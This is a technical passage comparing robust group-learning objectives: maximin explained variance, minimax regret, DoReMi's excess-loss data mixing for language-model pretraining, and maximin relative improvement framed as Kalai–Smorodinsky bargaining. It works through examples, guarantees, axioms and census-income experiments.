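Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, study linear regression in which each group has its own coefficients $b_g$, so that $Y = X^\top b_g + \varepsilon$. They center the outcomes, which makes a prediction of zero the same as predicting the average. The explained variance of a shared coefficient vector $\beta$ is the amount by which it improves on that prediction:

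$$V_g(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\left[(Y - X^\top\beta)^2\right] = 2\beta^\top \Sigma b_g - \beta^\top \Sigma \beta.$$

Here $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ describes how the inputs vary together, and for simplicity it is the same in every group. The noise variance appears in both expected losses, so it cancels. The rule picks the $\beta$ that maximizes $\min_g V_g(\beta)$, so it is the gain rule with the zero prediction as its baseline.

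The convex hull of the groups' coefficient vectors is the set of all their weighted averages. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the solution is the point $\gamma$ in this hull closest to the origin, with squared distance measured by $\gamma^\top\Sigma\gamma$. With one input of variance 1 and two groups whose coefficients are 1 and 3, the hull is the interval from 1 to 3, so the solution is 1. The two-group example from the first section has the same gains, which is why the gain rule chose $t = 1$ there.

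One of their examples has two independent inputs. The first always has an effect of 1, and the effect of the second, $\eta$, is uniformly distributed between $-4$ and 6. Average-loss training gives the coefficients $(1, 1)$, which explain a variance of $2\eta$. This is 2 on average but ranges from $-8$ to 12. The max-min solution, $(1, 0)$, keeps the effect that all the data share and drops the one that changes sign, so it explains a variance of exactly 1 for every $\eta$.

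The rule returns $\beta = 0$ when the groups' effects conflict so strongly that the hull of their coefficients contains the origin. Some weighted average of the coefficients is then zero, and the same weighted average of the groups' explained variances is $-\beta^\top\Sigma\beta$, which is negative for any nonzero $\beta$. Any nonzero $\beta$ would therefore do worse than the zero prediction in at least one group.

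Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a zero solution as a warning that an ordinary regression may mislead. That reading is sensible for a statistician looking for stable effects but less helpful to someone who has to deploy a model. With one input, three groups with a coefficient of 3 and one with $-0.1$ produce the zero solution. Each of the three loses a possible gain of 9 units to protect a group that could gain at most 0.01. A group with no predictable signal also forces the zero solution. Measured against a baseline of $p = 1/2$, the coin-flip client would still keep the model at $p = 1/2$, because any other value makes that client worse off. Subtracting a baseline removes noise from the comparison, but a group with nothing to gain can still determine the result.

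The groups in this method can be periods of time as well as groups of people. Meinshausen and Bühlmann forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate one minute ahead from the previous five minutes of returns on twelve financial futures. Least squares had over half a million training observations for 60 coefficients, yet it predicted well mainly in the early part of the training period and did much worse on the test data. For the max-min version, they split the training period into three equal blocks and used each as a group. The resulting model performed more steadily over time and did as well on the test data as in training. When the true groups are unknown, random subsamples can be used instead, but the theory then requires some of them to be pure, meaning that all their observations follow the same coefficients.

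Because the solution is a weighted average of the groups' own coefficients, one can fit the groups separately and combine the results. *Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) does this by changing only the last step of a standard method that averages separate fits. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) adds confidence regions for the solution.

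The original paper also considered minimizing the largest reducible loss, which for linear models is the regret rule. Meinshausen and Bühlmann preferred explained variance because regret is sensitive to small groups with unusual coefficients. If a tiny group with a coefficient of 11 joins the groups at 1 and 3, the regret solution moves from 2 to 6, while the explained-variance solution stays at 1. Adding a group either leaves the explained-variance solution unchanged or moves it closer to zero.

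### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, make the opposite choice. They start from a family $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions that the model might face after training, each of them a reweighting of the training data, and solve

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left[R_P(f) - \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(f')\right].$$

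If each distribution is one group, this is the regret rule. They illustrate its advantage with two groups and squared error. The outcome in group 1 is always 0.1, and in group 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only two models are available. One predicts 0.3 for everyone, and the other predicts 0.6.

| Prediction | Losses (1, 2) | Worst loss | Regrets (1, 2) | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
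| 0.3 | 0.04, 0.29 | 0.29 | 0, 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21, 0 | 0.21 |

The groups' true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a much better compromise. Because 0.25 of group 2's loss is noise, the level rule nevertheless selects 0.6, which reduces group 2's total loss by 0.03 but gives group 1 a large loss. If any prediction between 0 and 1 were available, the level rule would select 0.5, the regret rule would select 0.3, and the gain rule with a baseline of zero would select 0.1.

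Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where the regret rule does worse than the level rule. Three models have losses of $(0, 1)$, $(0.5, 0.9)$ and $(0.5 + \epsilon, 0.4)$ on two groups, for tiny $\epsilon$. Their regrets are $(0, 0.6)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5 + \epsilon, 0)$. The level rule selects the third model, which they call arguably the right choice. The regret rule selects the second, which lowers group 1's loss by only $\epsilon$ compared with the third and raises group 2's by $0.5$. It makes this bad trade because it gives strict priority to the worst-off group. The level rule does too, and would make the same trade if the losses themselves were $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5 + \epsilon, 0)$.

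#### The guarantee

Suppose no distribution in the family makes any example more than $B$ times as common as it is in the training data, and losses lie between 0 and 1. Agarwal and Zhang prove that with $n$ training examples, the model's worst regret exceeds the lowest achievable by at most a term of order $B/\sqrt{n}$. For squared error and a convex model class, this term can shrink as fast as $B/n$ if some model has almost no regret on every distribution. Under the same conditions, they show, the level rule's worst loss can still approach its optimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Regret can converge faster because much of the sampling noise in a raw loss cancels when one loss is subtracted from another on the same data.

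The two rules also give different guarantees for a group with clean data. If all groups follow the same pattern with different amounts of noise, the regret rule guarantees that each group's loss is close to its own noise level, while the level rule guarantees only that every group's loss is below roughly the noise level of the noisiest group.

#### The cost of finding each group's best loss

To compute regrets, the designer must first fit one model to each distribution in the family. Training then alternates between fitting a shared model to the weighted data and multiplying each distribution's weight by the exponential of its regret times a step size. Agarwal and Zhang suggest $n^2$ rounds for $n$ examples, to make the optimization error as small as the statistical error. For 10,000 examples that is 100 million rounds, each with a complete model fit, so the procedure is mostly useful as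 a proof that a solution is computable. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) looks for practical algorithms.

A small group's best loss is also hard to estimate. A linear model with 10 coefficients fitted to 50 examples will fit some of the noise, so on average its training loss will be lower than the true model's by 20% of the noise variance. A shared model that was exactly right would therefore appear to have a regret of that size in the group. In a group with 5,000 examples, the apparent regret would be only 0.2% of the noise variance, so the small group would receive extra weight even though the shared model was already right for both.

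Agarwal and Zhang propose a scaled version that divides each distribution's regret by a measure of how poorly the training data cover it. For squared error this measure is the distribution's own $B$, which is 20 for a group that makes up 5% of the data and 2 for a group that makes up half. The scaled rule therefore allows ten times as much regret in the small group as in the large one. This prevents badly estimated regrets from dominating, but it also weakens protection for the groups a designer may have adopted the rule to help.

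### DoReMi: choosing training data by excess loss

A language model's training data come from several domains, such as web pages, books and computer code, and someone has to decide how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set these proportions automatically in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mix of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with a version of group DRO that compares domains by excess loss, the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
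3. Average the domain weights over the whole proxy run, discard the proxy, and train a large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in those proportions.

A high excess loss is meant to mark text that a model of this size can learn but the proxy has not learned yet. Random text gives both models a high loss, and very easy text gives both a low one, so neither gains weight. Oren and colleagues had already subtracted a reference loss in their topic-based method, but their reference was a simple model of word pairs. Xie and colleagues give the reference and the proxy the same size and design so that their losses are on a similar scale.

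#### The update and the clipping

At each step of the proxy run, the algorithm draws text equally from all $k$ domains. For the $N_i$ tokens (words or pieces of words) from domain $i$, it computes

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \max\left\{\ell_{\theta,j} - \ell_{\mathrm{ref},j},\, 0\right\},$$

where $\ell_{\theta,j}$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref},j}$ are the losses of the proxy and the reference on token $j$. It then updates the domain weights:

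$$\alpha_i \leftarrow (1-c)\,\frac{\alpha_i e^{\eta\lambda_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_j e^{\eta\lambda_j}} + \frac{c}{k}.$$

Finally, it updates the proxy on the weighted loss. The experiments used $\eta = 1$ and $c = 0.001$, where $c$ keeps every weight above zero.

Suppose two domains have equal weights. The proxy's loss minus the reference's is 0.6 and $-0.2$ on two tokens from domain A, and 0.1 and 0 on two tokens from domain B. Clipping replaces the $-0.2$ with zero, so $\lambda_A = 0.3$ and $\lambda_B = 0.05$. The new weights are about 0.562 and 0.438.

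Xie and colleagues clip because the group DRO algorithm requires nonnegative losses, but clipping also changes what the method measures. Without clipping, domain A's excess would be 0.2. With clipping, tokens on which the proxy does better no longer offset those on which it does worse, so a domain can have a positive excess even if the two models are equally good there on average. If their per-token differences are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the clipped excess is about $0.4s$. Clipping can therefore bring some noise back into the comparison in domains where the two models disagree a lot.

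#### What the objective amounts to

Apart from the clipping, minimizing the largest excess over the reference is the same as maximizing the smallest gain over it, so DoReMi's objective is the gain rule with a trained model as its baseline. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that in their setting, any baseline that is a weighted average of the groups' coefficients makes the problem trivial, because every other model does worse than the baseline for some group. If the reference had reached the lowest possible average loss on its own mix of domains, no model of the same size could beat it on every domain, and the proxy could at best match it.

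DoReMi probably finds new weights mainly because training stops well before that point and because the average includes the early steps, when the proxy lags behind the reference model in every domain. Xie and colleagues report that the weights changed quickly during the first 50,000 of 200,000 steps and then settled, and that a smaller training budget might require drastically different weights. The weights therefore seem to reflect which domains a model learns slowly more than the solution to a max-min problem.

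#### Results in 2023

The main experiments used The Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, and training both took 8% as much computation as training the 8-billion-parameter main model. Accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose from 20.0% with The Pile's default weights to 26.6% with DoReMi's, and the DoReMi model reached the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Perplexity improved on all 22 domains, including those whose weight had fallen.

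Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random domains need few examples, which leaves room for domains in between, and that learning from these carries over to the others. Other proxy sizes gave smaller gains (lower log-perplexity is better):

| Proxy size | Average accuracy (%) | Log-perplexity in the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (default weights) | 20.0 | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 21.1 | 1.63 |
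| 150 million | 22.5 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 26.6 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 22.4 | 1.58 |

Only one proxy size produced the headline gain of 6.5 points, and the others gained between 1 and 2.5 points. The weights also varied widely with proxy size. The 280-million-parameter proxy raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from 11% to 61%. The 1-billion-parameter proxy gave it only 12% and put 33% on a different web collection, OpenWebText2. Xie and colleagues suspect that several quite different mixes are locally optimal and that group DRO works less well on larger proxies.

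The best evidence for subtracting a reference loss comes from a DoReMi experiment that left it out, so that the proxy model upweighted domains with high raw loss. With main models of 280 million parameters, log-perplexity in the worst domain was then 2.66, which is worse than the 2.39 with default weights and the 2.19 with full DoReMi.

On GLaM, a dataset with 8 domains, one round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. Xie and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using each round's weights to train the next reference. The second round's weights did about as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the evaluation tasks.

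### Replications and later data-mixing methods

Independent results for DoReMi are mixed. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains, five of which had only two or three domains. No existing method consistently had a lower average test perplexity than using equal amounts of each domain. This includes DoReMi, which needs two extra training runs. They attribute DoReMi's result to its update rule, which assumes that training on one domain lowers the loss on that domain only. However, they scored the methods by the average over domains, while DoReMi optimizes for the worst one.

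DoReMi looks better when compared with a dataset's default proportions. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, implemented several methods in one framework and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens. At both scales, DoReMi improved perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, since default proportions often reflect little more than how much text was available.

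*Chameleon* (2025) cites two earlier papers that found DoReMi's weights unstable or hard to reproduce, and reports that finding the weights took 7.4 GPU-hours for a base model that took 56 hours to train. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes large oscillations in the weights during the proxy run and reports that the search uses more than 87 times as much compute as its own method. Both papers promote a competing method, but the instability they describe is consistent with the original results, in which the two proxy sizes gave different weights.

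Other work questions whether one fixed mix is the right target. *RegMix-D* (2026) changes the mix during training and reports better results than a fixed mix from the same family of methods. *TANDEM* (2026) reports clear gains over DoReMi and other baselines when data are scarce, but comparable results when data are plentiful.

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, separates methods like DoReMi, which optimize the mix while training one proxy, from methods that train many small models on different mixes and predict the best one. *LinMix* (2026), a predictive method, fits a linear model to the results of 512 or 1,024 small proxies and uses it to predict scores on chosen benchmarks, with up to 288 domains. Predictive methods like this don't optimize for a worst-off group. DoReMi's max-min objective was largely a substitute for knowing what the model would be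 used for, and a designer who cares mainly about benchmark scores can now optimize for them directly.

### Which groups each reference favors

If the reference model is poor, excess loss is a poor estimate of how much a group can gain. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1 in domain A and 2 in domain B. The reference was trained on little data from domain A and has a loss of 3 there, but it has the optimal loss of 2 in domain B. If the proxy's losses are 3 and 2.5, the excess losses are 0 and 0.5, so DoReMi shifts weight toward B, even though the true regret is 2 in A and only 0.5 in B. For the same reason, a dialect that is rare in the reference model's data could look like noise. Repeating the procedure might make the error worse, because a domain that loses weight in one round gets a weaker reference in the next.

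Using exact regrets would avoid this error, but it favors groups with much to gain. A group's gain over a baseline equals its largest possible gain minus its regret. If every group has a regret of 1, a group that could have gained 10 units gains 9, and a group that could have gained half a unit ends up half a unit below the baseline. Han and colleagues found this pattern in North Dakota income data, where minimax regret left white workers worse off than predicting the average would have.

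Explained variance has the opposite bias. It gives the most influence to the group with the weakest signal, because the smallest gain can never exceed what that group could gain. That group cannot fall below the baseline, but it can hold back all the others, as the group with a coefficient of $-0.1$ did. The choice between the two rules therefore affects whether groups that are hard or easy to help have more influence.

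The methods also define groups differently. For explained variance, the groups can be known populations, blocks of time or random subsamples. Minimax regret covers any finite list of reweightings the designer specifies. DoReMi's groups are sources of text, so it offers no guarantee to particular readers or writers. Xie and colleagues expect finer domains to improve the results, but warn that very fine domains could lead the rule to put all its weight on a few worst-case examples.

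Explained variance takes the zero prediction as its starting point, which is easy to interpret and favors no group's model over another's. DoReMi starts from the reference model, whose quality in each domain depends on the default mix. Minimax regret has no starting point and uses only each group's ideal.

The first two methods do little to stop one group from controlling the result. The scaled version of minimax regret limits the influence of groups with little data, but not of large groups with distant ideals. DoReMi averages each domain's weight over the run, which dampens brief surges. However, its constant $c$ only guarantees each of the 22 domains a share of about 0.005%, and one domain still received 61%.

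All three methods subtract a reference from each group's loss, which shifts its zero point but keeps its units, so a unit of improvement can still mean different things in different groups. DoReMi uses a common unit, loss per token, for every domain, but an improvement of 0.1 may matter much more in computer code than in film subtitles.

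## Relative improvement: group learning as a bargaining problem

Comparing gains gives the most influence to the group with the weakest signal, while comparing regrets favors the group with the most to gain. Han and colleagues propose a rule between the two, maximin relative improvement, which compares what share of its possible improvement each group gets. In their credit scoring example, borrowers with long credit histories might have 100 points to gain from a good model, and those with little credit history only 20. A model that leaves both groups 10 points short of their ideals gives them equal regret, but the first group gets 90% of its possible improvement and the second gets 50%.

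### From training to bargaining

The proposal rests on the translation described in the first section, with groups as players and the baseline model as the disagreement point. It matches each training method to a known bargaining solution:

| Training method | What it compares | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | losses | Rawlsian |
| Maximin explained variance | gains | egalitarian |
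| Minimax regret | regrets | equal-loss |
| Maximin relative improvement | shares of the possible gain | Kalai–Smorodinsky |

Bargaining theory usually assumes that the set of possible outcomes is convex, so that a mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. The set of losses that a model class can achieve may not be convex. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and two groups have losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-2)^2$. The models $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 2$ give losses of (0, 4) and (4, 0), but no model gives the halfway point (2, 2). This doesn't matter, because $\theta = 1$ gives (1, 1), which is better for both groups. Han and colleagues prove that whenever the loss and the model class are convex, if no model achieves a given mixture, some model does at least as well for every group and better for at least one.

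Bargaining fits group learning better as mathematics than as a description, because groups in a dataset do not negotiate and cannot refuse a model. If a group could leave and train its own model on plenty of data, it would reach its ideal point and have no reason to share a model. The analogy therefore makes sense only where one model has to serve everyone and the alternative is the baseline.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, chose a different disagreement point. They study how several groups should share the burden of exploration in multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly tries options with unknown payoffs. A group's utility is how much better it does than it would have done learning on its own, so the disagreement point is what the group can achieve alone. Han and colleagues use that as the ideal point. The two settings differ in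 how much groups can learn from each other's data. A hospital with few patients might well do better with a shared model than with its own, so the bandit version seems more realistic for that hospital.

### Regret divided by possible gain

Relative improvement has a second form that makes its behavior easier to see. If $\rho_g(f)$ is group $g$'s relative improvement and $G_g(f)$ is its gain over the baseline, then

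$$\rho_g(f) = 1 - \frac{R_g(f) - R_g(f_g^*)}{G_g(f_g^*)}.$$

Maximizing the smallest $\rho_g$ is the same as dividing each group's regret by its possible gain and minimizing the largest result. The baseline affects the answer only through these divisors.

Han and colleagues illustrate the rule with a linear regression on one input. The input's coefficient is 2 in group 1 and 7 in group 2, and the baseline predicts zero. If the input has a variance of 1, group 1 can gain at most 4 units and group 2 at most 49. The gain rule is added here for comparison:

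| Rule | Shared coefficient | Gains (1, 2) | Relative improvement (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 2 | 4, 24 | 100%, 49% |
| Relative improvement | 3.11 | 2.8, 33.9 | 69%, 69% |
| Regrets | 4.5 | −2.25, 42.75 | −56%, 87% |

For two positive coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$, the relative-improvement answer is their harmonic mean, $2b_1b_2/(b_1+b_2)$, and the regret answer is their ordinary mean.

### Why no group ends below the baseline

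Suppose the baseline $f_0$ is one of the available models, and let $f_{\mathrm{RI}}$ be the model that the rule selects. Every group's relative improvement under $f_0$ is zero, and $f_{\mathrm{RI}}$ has the highest minimum of any available model, so

$$\min_g \rho_g(f_{\mathrm{RI}}) \ge \min_g \rho_g(f_0) = 0.$$

Every group's relative improvement is therefore at least zero. Since the possible gains are positive, this means that $R_g(f_{\mathrm{RI}}) \le R_g(f_0)$ for every group.

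The argument fails for minimax regret because the baseline does not give all groups the same regret. In the regression, the baseline's regrets are 4 and 49. Minimax regret lowers the larger and raises the smaller until both are 6.25, so group 1 ends up worse off than with no model. With one input, this happens whenever one coefficient is more than three times the other.

The same argument proves the same guarantee for the gain rule, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer relative improvement to gains. The guarantee covers only each group's average loss, so individual members can still do worse than under the baseline. If the designer estimates the losses from a sample, the guarantee holds exactly only on that sample. And if the baseline is not in the model class, for instance because it is a deployed model of another type, the class may contain no model that beats it for every group. Han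 and colleagues call such a bargaining problem degenerate.

### What the axioms require

For two groups that share a model, the four axioms that single out Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution are:

- Pareto optimality, in the strong sense defined in the first section.
- Symmetry: if the groups could swap places without changing the problem, they get equal results.
- Scale invariance: adding a constant to one group's losses, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change which model the rule selects.
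- Individual monotonicity: if new models become available and the other group's best result stays the same, this group does not end up worse off.

Two more axioms help compare the rules. Strong monotonicity requires that adding models never makes any group worse off, as long as the baseline stays the same. Independence requires that removing models the rule did not select leaves its choice unchanged.

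Han and colleagues rate the rules as follows. One rule, John Nash's solution, maximizes the product of the groups' gains. An asterisk marks an entry that appears to be wrong.

| Rule | Pareto optimality | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement, two groups | strong | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
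| Relative improvement with leximin, more groups | strong | modified | yes | no | modified | no |
| Nash | strong | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Equal gains | weak | yes | no | no* | no* | yes |
| Equal regrets | weak | yes | no | no | no* | modified |

For two groups, Han and colleagues state individual monotonicity without the condition about the other group's best result, and they describe it as a guarantee that richer model classes benefit every group. That claim is too strong, because in the two-group example from the first section, adding the models beyond $t = 2$ moves the relative-improvement answer from 1.43 to 1.5 and raises group 1's loss from 0.18 to 0.25. The table marks strong monotonicity as violated, which is consistent with this example.

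Once the condition is in place, the regret rule also satisfies individual monotonicity for two groups with strictly convex losses. Suppose new models leave group 1's best result unchanged, and the regret rule then selects a model that is worse for group 2. Group 2's regret would be higher and, because the rule equalizes the two regrets, so would group 1's regret and loss. But the old model is still available and better for both groups, so the rule could not have selected the new one. The gain rule also satisfies individual monotonicity, which follows from strong monotonicity. It satisfies independence too, because removing other models does not change any group's gain from the selected one. Scale invariance is therefore the main property that separates relative improvement from the gain and regret rules.

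Han and colleagues leave group DRO out of the table because they think it has the same structure as the gain and regret rules. But adding a constant to one group's losses can change the group DRO solution, while it has no effect on the solution under either of the other rules.

#### Which axioms conflict

No solution has all of these properties. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* states that, among solutions that are weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant, only Nash's is independent and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is monotonic. In the example above, Nash's rule selects $t \approx 1.27$ whether or not the models beyond $t = 2$ are available. Someone who thinks unused models should not affect the choice has a reason to prefer Nash's rule.

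*Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) shows that, for a wide class of cooperative games and given some weak further axioms, only egalitarian solutions satisfy strong monotonicity. These solutions require utilities that can be compared between people. A designer who wants to promise that better technology will never hurt a group therefore needs a common unit of utility, which scale invariance rules out.

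Even the gain rule provides this guarantee only if it makes gains exactly equal and discards any surplus. Suppose only one model beats the baseline, with gains of 1 and 5 for two groups. If a model with gains of 2 and 2 then becomes available, a max-min rule switches to it, and the second group's gain falls from 5 to 2.

#### More than two groups

The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that no solution satisfies all four of the original axioms when there are three or more groups. Equal shares may also be wasteful or impossible to achieve. Han and colleagues therefore follow Imai and apply leximin to the relative improvements, although the max-min model is already the leximin model when losses are strictly convex.

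The axioms change in three ways. Symmetry requires only that relabeling the groups relabels the results in the same way. Individual monotonicity protects a group only when new models leave the whole range of results available to the other groups unchanged. A limited form of independence applies when removing models leaves every group's ideal the same. Imai showed that only the leximin version satisfies these three axioms together with Pareto optimality and scale invariance.

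### The census experiment

To see how much groups differ in what they can gain, Han and colleagues used data from the 2018 American Community Survey on people who worked full-time all year. They used linear regressions to predict the logarithm of income from one input at a time: age, education, whether the person was married, or whether they were the householder (the survey's reference person for the household). They divided the workers in each of the 50 states by sex, and separately into white and non-white, which made 400 configurations across the four inputs. The baseline was the overall mean.

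The gap ratio is men's possible gain divided by women's, or white workers' possible gain divided by non-white workers'. Across all configurations, its median was 0.80, and it ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. The two groups' possible gains were similar, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, in 27% of configurations. In another 26%, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other.

| Division | Input | Median gap ratio | Range | Near-symmetric states | States with a ratio below 0.5 or above 2 |
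|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | age | 1.32 | 0.58–2.02 | 38% | 2% |
| | education | 0.88 | 0.33–1.31 | 66% | 4% |
| | married | 1.62 | 0.71–2.18 | 8% | 14% |
| | householder | 1.01 | 0.37–1.81 | 52% | 6% |
| Race | age | 0.61 | 0.10–3.48 | 20% | 34% |
| | education | 0.69 | 0.15–1.84 | 24% | 12% |
| | married | 0.53 | 0.18–2.96 | 8% | 50% |
| | householder | 0.30 | 0.04–2.85 | 0% | 86% |

The most striking case was North Dakota with age as the input and workers divided by race, where the gap ratio was 0.10. Minimax regret gave white workers −74% of their possible improvement and non-white workers 82%, while the new rule gave both groups 57%. In the same state, with education as the input and workers divided by sex, minimax regret gave men −28% and women 58%. In Hawaii, with age as the input and workers divided by race, the gap ratio was 3.48, and minimax regret gave white workers 78% and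 non-white workers 24%.

For two groups, the new rule produces equal percentages by construction, so they are not an experimental finding. The experimental evidence is the gap ratios, which show that groups often differ enough for the choice of rule to matter. Han and colleagues chose the states they examined in detail because the differences there were large.

The percentages also don't show how large the trade is. If non-white workers' possible gain in North Dakota is one unit, white workers' possible gain is about 0.10. Switching from minimax regret to the new rule improves the result for white workers by about 0.13 units and worsens it for non-white workers by 0.25. An error in predicted income means the same thing in both groups, so someone could reasonably object to the switch. White workers are a large majority in the state, though, so the average error over all workers probably falls.

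These are small linear models, and adding inputs reduced the asymmetry. With all four inputs, the gap ratios in California were 1.22 for sex and 1.14 for race. But in North Dakota they were still 0.53 and 0.32, and in Hawaii the ratio for race was 1.71. Han and colleagues report that a gradient-based version of each method, designed for nonlinear models, gave results consistent with the exact solutions.

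### How much depends on the baseline

Scale invariance takes the choice of unit away from the designer, but the choice of baseline can do similar work. In the first section's example, moving the baseline changes the relative-improvement answer as follows:

| Baseline | Possible gains (1, 2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 0.9$ | 0.01, 4.41 | 1.09 |
| $t = 0.5$ | 0.25, 6.25 | 1.33 |
| $t = 0$ | 1, 9 | 1.5 |
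| $t = -3$ | 16, 36 | 1.8 |
| $t = -20$ | 441, 529 | 1.95 |

If the baseline is close to group 1's ideal of $t = 1$, that group has little to gain. The rule divides the group's regret by this small possible gain, which keeps the answer close to 1. If the baseline is very bad for everyone, the groups' possible gains are nearly equal, and the answer approaches $t = 2$, the regret rule's answer. A designer can get any answer between 1 and 2 by choosing a baseline below 1.

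Han and colleagues reply that this dependence is unavoidable because improvement is only meaningful relative to a starting point. They argue that each baseline defines a different bargaining problem, and that a field's conventions will usually determine which baseline to use. With the mean as the baseline, and outcomes centered so that each group's average is zero, relative improvement is the shared model's $R^2$ in a group (the fraction of variance explained) divided by the best $R^2$ possible for that group.

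But when the groups' averages differ, the overall mean lies closer to the larger group's average, so it is not a fully neutral baseline. It is the constant that minimizes the average squared error over everyone, which makes it a simple ERM model, the kind of baseline that Han and colleagues advise against.

Suppose 90% of workers belong to a group whose average outcome is 0, and 10% to a group whose average is 1. Using the overall mean of 0.1 as the baseline adds 0.01 to the majority's baseline loss and 0.81 to the minority's. If the inputs explain 0.1 units of variance in each group, the majority can gain 0.11 and the minority 0.91. The rule then gives a unit of the majority's regret about eight times as much weight as a unit of the minority's, although the inputs are equally informative for both. If the baseline were the midpoint, 0.5, both groups could gain 0.35 and would have equal weight.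 The baseline in the census results was the overall mean, which may explain some of their asymmetry.

### Groups with little to gain

Dividing by the possible gain causes trouble when that gain is close to zero. In the regression example, suppose group 2's coefficient stays at 7 while group 1's shrinks:

| Coefficient of group 1 | Possible gains (1, 2) | Shared coefficient | Relative improvement of each group |
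|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 49 | 3.11 | 69% |
| 1 | 1, 49 | 1.75 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 49 | 0.93 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.01, 49 | 0.20 | 6% |

In the last row, group 2 gains only 2.7 of a possible 49 units, to protect group 1, which could gain at most 0.01. Letting group 1's loss rise 0.8 units above the baseline would increase group 2's gain to 13 units.

The gain rule would choose a shared coefficient of 0.1 here. With one input, the relative-improvement rule always chooses a coefficient less than twice the gain rule's, so it only partly corrects the gain rule's bias toward the weakest signal. If the two groups' coefficients had opposite signs, both rules would return the baseline.

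Han and colleagues have no direct reply to this objection. They defend the rule by arguing that every group should receive at least the same fraction of what is achievable for it, however hard its task is. For someone who accepts that principle, the last row is the right answer, but it is hard to defend if a unit of loss means the same thing in both groups.

A small possible gain is also hard to estimate. Suppose group 1 has a coefficient of 0.1, a noise variance of 1 and 100 examples. The standard error of its estimated coefficient is 0.1, so estimates from 0 to 0.2 would be unsurprising. Over that range, the shared coefficient varies from almost 0 to 0.39, and group 2's gain varies from almost 0 to 5.3 units. Under the regret rule, the shared coefficient would move only from 3.5 to 3.6.

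The convergence theorem that Han and colleagues prove has the same weakness. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest possible gain of any group, and let $\hat f_{\mathrm{RI}}$ be the model fitted to the sample. With high probability,

$$\min_g \rho_g(\hat f_{\mathrm{RI}}) \ge \min_g \rho_g(f_{\mathrm{RI}}) - \frac{C}{\Delta}\,\max_g r_g,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $r_g$ limits the sampling error in group $g$'s loss. Under standard conditions $r_g$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group. Halving the smallest possible gain therefore means that the bound needs about four times as much data. The theorem also assumes that every group has something to gain and that the sampling error is below half of $\Delta$. These are conditions on the data rather than a remedy for groups that fail them.

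A designer could add a constant to every divisor to make the rule more stable. The rule would then move toward minimax regret and lose both scale invariance and the guarantee that no group ends below the baseline.

Adding groups makes the problem more likely, because each new group can lower the best achievable minimum but never raise it. Dividing the census workers by both sex and race would produce four groups in each state, some of them very small. The rule doesn't limit the influence of a group whose possible gain is tiny or badly estimated.

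### Larger models and the cost of leximin

The theory does not extend easily to neural networks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that in overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, strict convexity can fail and the usual tools for bounding sampling error no longer apply. They note that other robust methods share this difficulty. The rule also has nothing left to compare once a network fits every training example, which was also a problem for group DRO. In economics, *Nonconvex bargaining problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys axioms for the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions when the set of outcomes is not convex. Such results could help define the rule for neural networks, but they would not show that it works on new data.

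Han and colleagues also leave open how to compute the leximin version efficiently, and note that it becomes more complex as the number of groups grows. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-distribution Learning*, study approximate leximin training for raw group losses, a nonconvex objective. A version for relative improvement would also need an estimate of every group's ideal, so it would require a separate model for each group before the shared training begins.

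## Minimax Pareto fairness: when max-min leaves groups needlessly worse off

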